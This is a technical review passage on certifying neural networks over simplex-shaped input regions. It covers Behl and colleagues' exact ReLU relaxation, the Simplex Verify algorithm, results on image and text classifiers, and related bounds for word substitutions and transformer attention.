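A shorter argument gives the same result. The point (x, U(x)) is a weighted average of the points on the graph above the corners. Every convex relaxation contains the graph, so it must also contain (x, U(x)) and every point between (x, U(x)) and the graph.

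The geometric fact behind U was not new. *A Concave Optimization Algorithm for Matching Partially Overlapping Point Sets* (2017) uses its mirror image, the known result that the best convex lower bound of a concave function on a simplex is the affine function through its values at the corners.

The theorem does not extend to sigmoid or tanh, because neither function is convex. For a sigmoid neuron with one input, w = 4 and b = 0, the corner values are 0.5 and 0.98. At x = ½, U gives 0.74, but the neuron outputs 0.88, so U is not a sound upper bound.

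### Why a box needs so many more inequalities

An affine function of n inputs has n + 1 coefficients, so it can match a neuron's values at all n + 1 corners of a simplex. A box has 2ⁿ corners, and except in special cases, no single affine function matches the neuron at all of them. The box hull therefore comes from cutting the box into n! simplices and interpolating on each one.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* proves that this construction works for every convex activation. All n! pieces can give different inequalities, so for ten inputs in a box, a convex activation can need 3,628,800 upper bounds, compared with at most 1,260 for a ReLU. If the ten inputs lie in a simplex, one upper bound is enough for either activation.

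The simplex Δ is not one of the pieces of the box, so a verifier usually can't obtain U by picking an inequality from the box hull. In the unit square, for example, the cut runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but the long side of Δ runs along the other diagonal, from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

Anderson and colleagues had also studied products of several simplices, which lie between these two extremes. Such products occur when a network's input consists of several categories, such as a country and a product type, with one simplex for each. A box is also a product of simplices, because each of its n intervals is a simplex with two corners. Using the on/off variable δ from their box formulation, they need one inequality for each way of choosing one corner from every simplex. That makes 2ⁿ inequalities for a box, but only m + 1 for a single simplex with m inputs and the origin as a corner.

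The exact relaxation of a ReLU over one simplex was therefore already available, in a longer form, in the 2020 version of Anderson and colleagues' paper. Behl and colleagues object that this formulation still needs cutting planes. The objection is fair for a product of many simplices, but for one simplex a verifier can write out the m + 1 inequalities. The 2021 theorem adds a formula without δ, which linear bound propagation can use directly, and extends the result to every convex activation.

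### Three relaxations of one neuron

Behl and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the neuron

y = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1.25)

over the simplex with two inputs. The weighted sum is −1.25 at the origin, 0.75 at (1, 0) and −0.25 at (0, 1), so the outputs at the corners are 0, 0.75 and 0. The exact upper bound is therefore

y ≤ 0.75x₁.

The triangle relaxation uses only the range of the weighted sum, which runs from l = −1.25 to u = 0.75. Its upper line is

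y ≤ 0.375(2x₁ + x₂) = 0.75x₁ + 0.375x₂.

The minimum l must account for the origin. The paper's main text defines the bounds using the smallest and largest entries of w, which would give l = 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 here. The line would then be 0.75(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is −0.75 at the origin, below the true output of 0. The paper's supplement corrects this by including 0 in the minimum. The maximum needs the same correction when all weights are negative.

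The box hull has to replace the simplex with the unit square, whose fourth corner, (1, 1), has the output 1.75. Interpolating on the two halves of the square gives

y ≤ min(0.75x₁ + x₂, 1.75x₁).

The table compares the upper bounds at five inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | True output | Exact hull | Triangle relaxation | Box hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
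| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.875 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Even the exact hull must allow more than the true output at (½, ½), because this point is halfway between two corners with outputs 0.75 and 0.

Behl and colleagues describe the box hull as much looser than their own relaxation, which is true at (½, ½), but the two agree along both axes. The box hull exceeds the exact bound by the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and the triangle relaxation exceeds it by 0.375x₂. The box hull is therefore tighter than the triangle wherever x₁ < 0.375x₂, which is about 27% of the simplex. Averaged over the whole simplex, however, the box hull's excess is larger, at 0.167 compared with 0.125 for the triangle. Neither of these older relaxations is tighter everywhere, and using both together still leaves a gap. At (½, ½), the tighter of their two bounds is 0.5625,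 while the exact bound is 0.375.

The example also shows how Anderson and colleagues' extra variable disappears. Their three inequalities for this neuron are

y ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.25δ,  y ≤ x₁ − 0.25δ,  y ≤ 0.75δ.

To maximize y, a solver sets δ = x₁, where the second and third inequalities both give 0.75x₁. The first inequality is never stricter there, so the result is exactly the bound from the theorem.

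### When the exact bound beats the triangle

The triangle relaxation is convex and contains the neuron's graph, so the exact relaxation, which is the graph's convex hull, is never looser. But the two can be equal. The paper claims that the exact relaxation is provably tighter for every number of inputs, but the proof in the supplement omits the case of equality.

To see when they are equal, let w_min and w_max be the smallest and largest weights, counting the origin as a corner with weight 0. For an unstable ReLU, the triangle's upper line exceeds the exact bound at corner i by

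−l·(w_max − wᵢ)/(w_max − w_min) if wᵢ + b ≥ 0,
u·(wᵢ − w_min)/(w_max − w_min) if wᵢ + b < 0.

In the example, this gives 0.75 · (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.375 at (0, 1) and zero at the other two corners. Both upper bounds are affine, so their difference at any other point is a weighted average of the differences at the corners.

The exact bound is strictly tighter if and only if the weighted sum at some corner lies strictly between its minimum and maximum. Otherwise the two bounds coincide. This always happens with a single input, because the simplex then has only two corners, but it can also happen with more inputs. For y = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), both relaxations give y ≤ x₁ + x₂, and they still coincide if we add inputs with weight 0 or 2. Trained weights are rarely tied like this, so with two or more inputs the exact bound is strictly tighter for almost every unstable neuron in practice.

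The paper also states that the gap is proportional to the variance of the weights. The formulas do not support that:

- Doubling all weights and the constant b doubles the gap, but it multiplies the variance by four.
- The weights 2 and 0 with b = −1 have a positive variance, yet the gap is zero.

How much the exact relaxation improves on the triangle depends on how many weights lie between the extremes l and u, and where they lie. A corner contributes most when its weighted sum is exactly 0, because the gap between the triangle and the ReLU is largest there, at −lu/(u − l).

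### What changes on an ℓ1 ball

For an ℓ1 ball, the corners of the simplex represent the original image and the images in which one pixel uses up the whole budget. Suppose the weighted sum of a first-layer neuron is 0 at the original image and ranges from −a to a over the ball. If the attacker uses the whole budget on a pixel that the neuron is not connected to, the weighted sum remains 0. The triangle relaxation allows an output of a/2 at that corner because it depends only on the weighted sum, while the exact relaxation allows only 0. In a convolutional network, each first-layer neuron is connected to only a small patch of the image, so most corners of the ball correspond to changing a pixel outside that patch.

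At the original image, the exact relaxation also allows an output of a/2. It must, because the original image is the average of two images, one with the most influential pixel raised by the full ε and one with it lowered by the full ε, and the neuron outputs a for one of them and 0 for the other. In terms of z, the original image corresponds both to the origin and to the point that puts ½ on each of these two changes, and a solver can use whichever gives the worse bound. If all pixels have weights of the same size, the exact relaxation and the triangle therefore allow the same outputs for every image in the ball.

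The single upper bound depends on using z instead of the pixels. Take y = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) with |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. In terms of z, the bound is

y ≤ 2z₁⁺ + z₂⁺.

Eliminating z leaves two upper bounds on y in terms of the pixels, y ≤ 1 + x₁ and y ≤ 1 + x₁ + x₂. With m pixels there can be 2ᵐ⁻¹ such bounds, one for each combination of signs of all pixels except the most influential one. Doubling the number of inputs therefore avoids an exponential number of inequalities.

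### Sums of neurons

The theorem relaxes each neuron separately, but over a simplex it also gives the exact maximum of a sum of neurons with non-negative weights. Each neuron is a convex function of the input, so the sum is also convex and is largest at a corner. At the corners, every neuron's upper bound equals its true output, so the weighted sum of the upper bounds has the same maximum as the weighted sum of the neurons.

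Take the neuron from the example and a second one with the weights swapped:

y₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1.25),  y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.25).

The exact relaxations give y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ ≤ 0.75, and the neurons reach 0.75 at (1, 0). The two triangle relaxations give an upper bound of 1.125. Over a box, a verifier may need a joint relaxation such as k-ReLU to get exact bounds on sums like this one.

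Separate relaxations do lose precision on differences, even when each one is exact. If a network subtracts y₁ from a copy of y₁, the true result is always 0. Relaxing the two copies separately allows one to take its upper bound of 0.75x₁ while the other stays at its lower bound. At x₁ = 0.625 and x₂ = 0, this gives a difference of 0.47. Trained networks normally have weights of both signs, so separate relaxations lose some precision on them too.

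## Certifying whole networks over simplex inputs: the algorithm and its results

The exact relaxation applies to a neuron whose inputs lie in a simplex, but only a network's first layer receives such inputs. Behl and colleagues extend the relaxation to later layers by enclosing each layer's outputs in a new simplex. They then bound the whole network with a variant of tuned backsubstitution.

### Passing the simplex from layer to layer

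The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a limit on their sum is enough to place them in a scaled simplex. Their sum is a convex function of the layer's input and therefore largest at a corner of the input simplex, which makes the limit easy to find:

1. Compute the layer's outputs at every corner of its input simplex, that is, at the origin and at each unit vector.
2. Add up the outputs at each corner. Call the largest sum α.
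3. Divide the layer's weights and constants by α. Since ReLU(z/α) = ReLU(z)/α, this divides every output by α, and the outputs now add up to at most 1.
4. Multiply the next layer's weights by α, so that the network still computes the same function.

Take a layer with the neuron from the previous section and a second one:

y₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1.25),  y₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + 0.5).

| Corner (x₁, x₂) | y₁ | y₂ | Sum |
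|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Here α = 1.5, so the new simplex contains all non-negative pairs with y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.5. It excludes (0.75, 1.5), which a box around the outputs would allow. But it contains (1.5, 0), although y₁ never exceeds 0.75.

This loss can be much larger in a wide layer. If 100 neurons can all reach 1 at the same corner, then α = 100, and the new simplex includes points where any one of them is 100 and the others are 0.

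The exact relaxation of a neuron in the next layer is exact only over this enlarged simplex, so it can be looser than the triangle relaxation, which uses separately computed bounds on the neuron's weighted sum. Two possible neurons in the next layer show that either bound can be the better one:

| Neuron | Range of its weighted sum | Upper line of the triangle | Bound from the new simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
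| ReLU(y₁ − 0.5) | −0.5 to 0.25 | y₁/3 | 2y₁/3 |
| ReLU(0.5y₁ + y₂ − 0.75) | −0.75 to 0.75 | 0.25y₁ + 0.5y₂ | 0.5y₂ |

The triangle bound is tighter for the first neuron because its range reflects the true maximum of y₁, while the simplex bound is tighter for the second because it treats y₁ and y₂ separately. Behl and colleagues therefore keep both upper bounds for every neuron. In the first layer, the simplex is the true input region, so the simplex bound is never looser than the triangle bound.

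### The Simplex Verify algorithm

Backsubstitution needs a single upper bound per neuron. Behl and colleagues' solver, Simplex Verify, takes a weighted average of the two. Let L be a neuron's weighted sum, U_tri the upper line of its triangle and U_simp the new bound. For any weights a and ā between 0 and 1, the neuron's output y satisfies

a·L ≤ y ≤ ā·U_tri + (1 − ā)·U_simp.

The lower line is the usual one with an adjustable slope, so only ā is new. Computing U_simp for a whole layer takes only one extra matrix, the same size as W, with entries ReLU(Wᵢⱼ + bᵢ) − ReLU(bᵢ). A zero weight gives a zero entry, so this matrix stays sparse for a convolutional layer.

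The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with the difference between the correct score and a wrong one.
2. Go back through the layers by backsubstitution, using a·L as each neuron's lower bound and the weighted average as its upper bound.
3. At the input, an expression c + Σ gᵢxᵢ remains. Its minimum over the simplex is c plus the smallest gᵢ, or just c if no gᵢ is negative.
4. Compute how this minimum changes with every a and ā, adjust the weights to raise it, and move any weight that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end.
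5. Repeat from step 1. As in α-CROWN, the search can stop after any round.

One round takes about as long as two backward passes through the network, or twice as long as CROWN.

An average can prove properties that neither bound proves alone. Add the neuron z = ReLU(y₁ + 0.2y₂ − 0.4) to the example, and suppose the property is z + 0.2y₂ < 0.42. The true maximum is 0.35. The weighted sum inside z ranges from −0.4 to 0.35, so the two upper bounds are

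U_tri = (7/15)(y₁ + 0.2y₂)  and  U_simp = (11/15)y₁.

If we use the exact bounds for y₁ and y₂, backsubstitution gives an expression in x₁ and x₂ with these values at the corners:

| Corner | ā = 1, triangle only | ā = 0, new bound only | ā = 0.735 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.147 | 0.100 | 0.134 |
| (1, 0) | 0.350 | 0.550 | 0.403 |
| (0, 1) | 0.440 | 0.300 | 0.403 |

The largest value in each column is the upper bound. The triangle gives 0.44 and the new bound gives 0.55, so neither proves the property. Averaging the two lowers the maximum to 0.403, which is enough to prove it.

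### Results on ℓ1 balls

Behl and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers under ℓ1 changes. The radius was 0.35 for MNIST, 0.2 for the largest CIFAR-10 network and 0.5 for the other CIFAR-10 networks. They used all 10,000 MNIST test images and 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images. All but one of the networks were trained against SLIDE, a gradient attack designed for ℓ1 balls, at smaller radii than those used for testing.

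The main baseline, the same solver without the new upper bound, amounts to triangle relaxations with tuned slopes. It ran for six rounds and Simplex Verify for three, so that both took the same time, about 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per image. The table shows verified accuracy, except in the last column, which gives accuracy under attack. The active-set column comes from the paper's supplement.

| Network | ReLUs | Tuned triangle bounds | Active Set | Simplex Verify | Exact relaxation, Gurobi | Under attack |
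|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Wide | not listed | 31.0% | 43.0% | 44.6% | 45.2% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Base | 3,172 | 33.6% | 45.5% | 48.0% | 48.6% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide | 6,244 | 17.9% | 26.8% | 28.8% | 29.4% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide, normal training | 6,244 | 13.5% | 20.9% | 22.4% | 23.7% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Deep | 6,756 | 10.8% | 10.9% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Medium | 16,634 | 48.8% | – | 59.4% | – | 80.5% |
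| CIFAR-10, Big | 49,402 | 60.0% | – | 66.4% | – | 82.3% |

The comparison with the tuned triangle bounds is the most informative because both methods use the same hardware, running time and bounds on the hidden neurons. The new upper bound added 13.6 points on MNIST and 14.4 on the Base network, but only 2.6 on the Deep network. The gain there may be smaller because the simplex enclosures get looser from layer to layer, but this is a guess, since Behl and colleagues do not report how much of the gain comes from the first layer.

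Simplex Verify comes within 1.3 points of the optimum that Gurobi finds for the same relaxation, although it adjusts its weights only three times. The paper describes it as nearly three orders of magnitude faster than Gurobi, which took 23 to 72 seconds per image. Part of that speedup comes from the hardware, because Simplex Verify ran on a GPU and Gurobi ran on four CPU threads. The paper's text also reports that the exact relaxation gains up to 16.5% over the triangle relaxation when Gurobi solves both, but the largest difference in its results is 14.5 points, on the Base network, where the triangle relaxation reached 34.1%.

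The new bounds did not make the linear programs harder to solve. On the CIFAR-10 Wide network with SLIDE training, Gurobi's average time fell from 115 to 72 seconds, and on Base it hardly changed.

Active Set, the dual solver for the box hull, reached 45.5% on Base in 4.63 seconds. It had to replace the simplex with the unit box for the first layer but still recovered most of the gain, which suggests that treating a neuron's inputs separately matters more than the exact shape of the region. The simplex relaxation scored 2.5 points higher on Base in about a hundredth of the time. Active Set ran for only 100 iterations after its start-up phase, and longer runs might have narrowed the accuracy gap. Behl and colleagues suggest combining the upper bounds of both relaxations.

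All of these methods leave many images undecided. On MNIST, the verified accuracy of 44.6% is more than 50 points below the accuracy under attack. All the compared runs used the tuned triangle relaxation to bound the hidden neurons, and none split problems into cases. Using the new upper bound for the hidden neurons too could improve the results.

### What the radius allows

If colour values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 lets an attacker shift one colour value of one pixel by half its range, or 127 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by one step each on the usual 255-step scale. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 lets all 3,072 values change by two steps, a total change about 48 times as large, but no single pixel can change visibly. The two kinds of certificate therefore cover different attacks, and their verified accuracies are not comparable.

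The experiments use the whole ℓ1 ball as the input region, which includes impossible inputs with pixel brightness below 0 or above 1. Including these inputs may have left some images undecided.

Later work makes it possible to exclude such inputs at the last step with little computation. In the simplex description of the ball, limiting a pixel to valid brightness puts an upper limit on its entries zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻. The region is then a box cut by the inequality Σ z ≤ 1. Complete clipping, from *Clip-and-Verify* by Zhou and colleagues, minimises a linear expression exactly over any such region. It does this by solving a fractional knapsack problem, raising the entry that lowers the expression most per unit to its limit, then the next, until the entries sum to 1.

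For example, let ε = 0.2, and suppose backsubstitution has produced the expression 0.8 − z₁⁺ − 0.6z₂⁺. Its minimum over the full simplex is −0.2, so the proof fails. If the first pixel already has brightness 0.95, it can rise by only 0.05, so z₁⁺ is at most 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The remaining 0.75 of the budget goes to the second pixel, and the minimum becomes 0.8 − 0.25 − 0.6 · 0.75 = 0.1, which proves the property. Zhou and colleagues developed clipping for branch and bound and do not discuss this use.

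### Arbitrary text beside a fixed image

For the second experiment, Behl and colleagues used ten of the 101 classes in UPMC Food-101, a collection of food photographs with recipes. The classifier uses a standard image network to turn the photograph into a list of numbers, averages the recipe's word vectors, and feeds both into a network with 1.8 million parameters. The image stays fixed, while an attacker may replace the recipe with any text made from the 1,000 most frequent words. To be certified, a photograph must keep its correct label for every such text.

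Three networks, trained with different emphasis on attacks, gave these results on 2,164 test images:

| | Strongly defended | Strongly defended, other weighting | Weakly defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered pairs | 86.3% | 87.3% | 92.3% |
| Accuracy under attack | 84.7% | 84.5% | 19.2% |
| Verified, tuned triangle bounds | 17.9% | 8.0% | 1.2% |
| Verified, Simplex Verify | 42.2% | 32.8% | 1.3% |

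Both verifiers took 0.08 seconds per image. On the first two networks, the new upper bound raised verified accuracy by more than 24 percentage points. On the third, the attack succeeded so often that no verifier could certify more than 19.2% of images, and Simplex Verify certified almost none.

A network that uses only the photograph reaches 87.82% accuracy, higher than either strongly defended network. Changes to the text cannot affect it, so it is perfectly robust in this test without a verifier. The third network does benefit from the text, but an attacker can easily fool it. Behl and colleagues say they wanted to measure the worst-case effect of the text, not to achieve perfect robustness. The experiment shows that their bounds are tighter on a hard problem, but not that a classifier can benefit from text and still be certified against arbitrary text.

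The classifier is also simpler than the best model for this dataset, which processes the recipe with BERT, a transformer language model. The simpler classifier averages word vectors, which discards word order, and the simplex can describe the text only because of this averaging.

### Certifying word substitutions with intervals

Most research on certifying text models considers smaller changes. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) had already described such changes with a simplex. In that paper, an attacker can replace up to δ words with synonyms, or up to δ characters with likely typos. Even the short sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 variants with up to three typos.

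For δ = 1, the region is the convex hull of the original sentence x₀ and all sentences p₁, …, p_M with one substitution, each written as a list of word or character vectors. For larger δ, Huang and colleagues stretch this shape away from x₀, so that its corners are x₀ and

x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀) for every m.

A sentence with δ substitutions is the average of δ such corners, so it lies inside the simplex. The stretching also adds impossible inputs, as it does for attacks on several pixels. Suppose replacing each of six words raises a score by 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 respectively, and the attacker may replace two. The true maximum increase is 3 + 1 = 4. The maximum over the simplex is 2 · 3 = 6, and the maximum over a box that lets all six words change is 8.

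Huang and colleagues use the simplex only in the first layer. They evaluate each first-layer neuron at every corner, take the smallest and largest values, and propagate ordinary intervals through the remaining layers. To keep the intervals tight, they use shallow convolutional networks and certified training. Behl and colleagues keep linear bounds throughout the network, and their networks were trained only against attacks, not for certification.

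*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker replace every word at once, each with one of up to eight similar words. The median IMDB film review then has 10³¹ variants. The verifier puts a box around the vectors of the permitted words at each position and propagates the resulting intervals through the network. During training, the network also learns to rearrange the word vectors so that the boxes fit them more closely.

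Their networks reached 75% accuracy under attack on IMDB, compared with 8% after normal training and 35% after training on randomly altered texts. These accuracies were measured by searching for substitutions that cause errors, and are not verified. Behl and colleagues describe both 2019 papers as replacing only a very small subset of words, which is not true of the paper by Jia and colleagues.

The exact relaxation with a single upper bound does not apply to this problem, because a separate choice at each position makes the region a product of many simplices. For a neuron that depends on the whole review, Anderson and colleagues' formulation for such products needs one inequality per variant, or 10³¹ for the median review. A verifier would again have to search for the few inequalities that matter.

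Interval methods also fail on deep text models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for intervals on BERT, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth. Its own method uses smoothing, which derives a guarantee from predictions on many randomly perturbed inputs. It certifies 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes another smoothing approach as structure-free because it works with any model. Smoothing guarantees usually hold only with high probability and apply to the smoothed classifier, so these percentages can't be compared directly with those of the other verifiers.

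### Transformers and the softmax

Transformers, the architecture behind BERT and current language models, contain operations that none of the relaxations described so far can handle. In an attention head, each word of the text computes a score for every word it can read. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into weights

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)),

and the head outputs the average of the words' value vectors with these weights. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they lie on a simplex. But the softmax is not convex, and the theorem of Behl and colleagues does not apply to it.

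Zhouxing Shi and colleagues certified small transformers with linear bounds in 2020, and Gregory Bonaert and colleagues did so with zonotopes in 2021. Bonaert's method enforces the condition that the weights add up to 1, while Shi's does not, as Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. A small example shows what the condition is worth. Let three scores each lie between 0 and ln 2, so that exp(sⱼ) lies between 1 and 2, and suppose the verifier needs the minimum of

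0·a₁ + 1·a₂ + 4·a₃.

Each weight lies between 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. These intervals alone give a lower bound of 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 raises the bound to 1.1, where the attacker's best choice is a = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The true minimum is 1.2, at a = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) show in *Vertex-Softmax* how to find the true minimum. With all other scores fixed, the expression either only rises or only falls as one score increases, so some minimum has every score at an end of its interval. At that minimum, the scores with the smallest coefficients take their upper ends and the rest take their lower ends. Sorting the scores by coefficient therefore leaves K + 1 candidates instead of 2ᴷ. In the example, the candidates' values are 1.67, 1.25, 1.2 and 1.67.

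On a small attention model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, this raised the share of certified images from 20.3% to 77.8%. On all ten digits, the share rose from 0.1% to only 1.2%. These percentages count only images the model classifies correctly. No verifier can obtain a better bound from the score intervals alone, so further gains require using how the scores depend on each other and on the values.

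Wei and colleagues had tightened the bounds on the softmax differently, by deriving convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds and using their tangent planes as linear bounds. At a radius of 5/256, this raised the share of inputs certified on a medium-sized MNIST attention network from 30.0% to 71.6%. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, with changes of up to 0.1 to the word vectors, the share rose only from 45.0% to 47.2%, so the softmax was evidently not the main cause of lost precision there.

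Another likely cause is the scores themselves, which are sums of products of two varying numbers. For x and y between 0 and 1, the product xy is at most x and at most y, and a verifier based on linear bounds can keep only one upper plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from the smaller of the two planes A and B, which we can write as

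min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B).

Relaxing this ReLU from below with slope λ gives (1 − λ)A + λB, a weighted average of the two planes. Simplex Verify averages its two upper bounds in the same way, and one version of Liu and colleagues' method also tunes the weights by gradient steps. In 1,400 tests on ten sentiment classifiers, including the compact language model TinyBERT, it was more precise than Shi's bounds in most cases. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

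Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, explains part of the difficulty. He studies a single attention head and measures its output along one fixed direction. If the word that computes the scores is fixed, the worst case is easy to find. Let hⱼ be word j's value in that direction. The output can reach a level r exactly if the words can be chosen so that

Σ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − r) ≥ 0,

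and each word contributes its own term, so the verifier can maximise the terms one by one. If the attacker has a finite list of substitutions for each word, the verifier can repeat this for every listed choice of the scoring word. The exact worst case is therefore computable for word substitutions. But if the scoring word and the others vary continuously in boxes, the problem is NP-hard even for two words.

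This suggests that replacing a list of words with a box, as Jia and colleagues did, can make the analysis of attention harder and less precise. But the exact method covers only one head that reads the words directly. After the first layer of a transformer, every position depends on many words, so a finite list of independent choices no longer describes its possible values.

For continuous regions, Ataei derives a relaxation whose error shrinks with the square of the region's radius. On all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These certificates bound how far one head's output can move when its input vectors change slightly, but they do not certify the whole model's next-word prediction.
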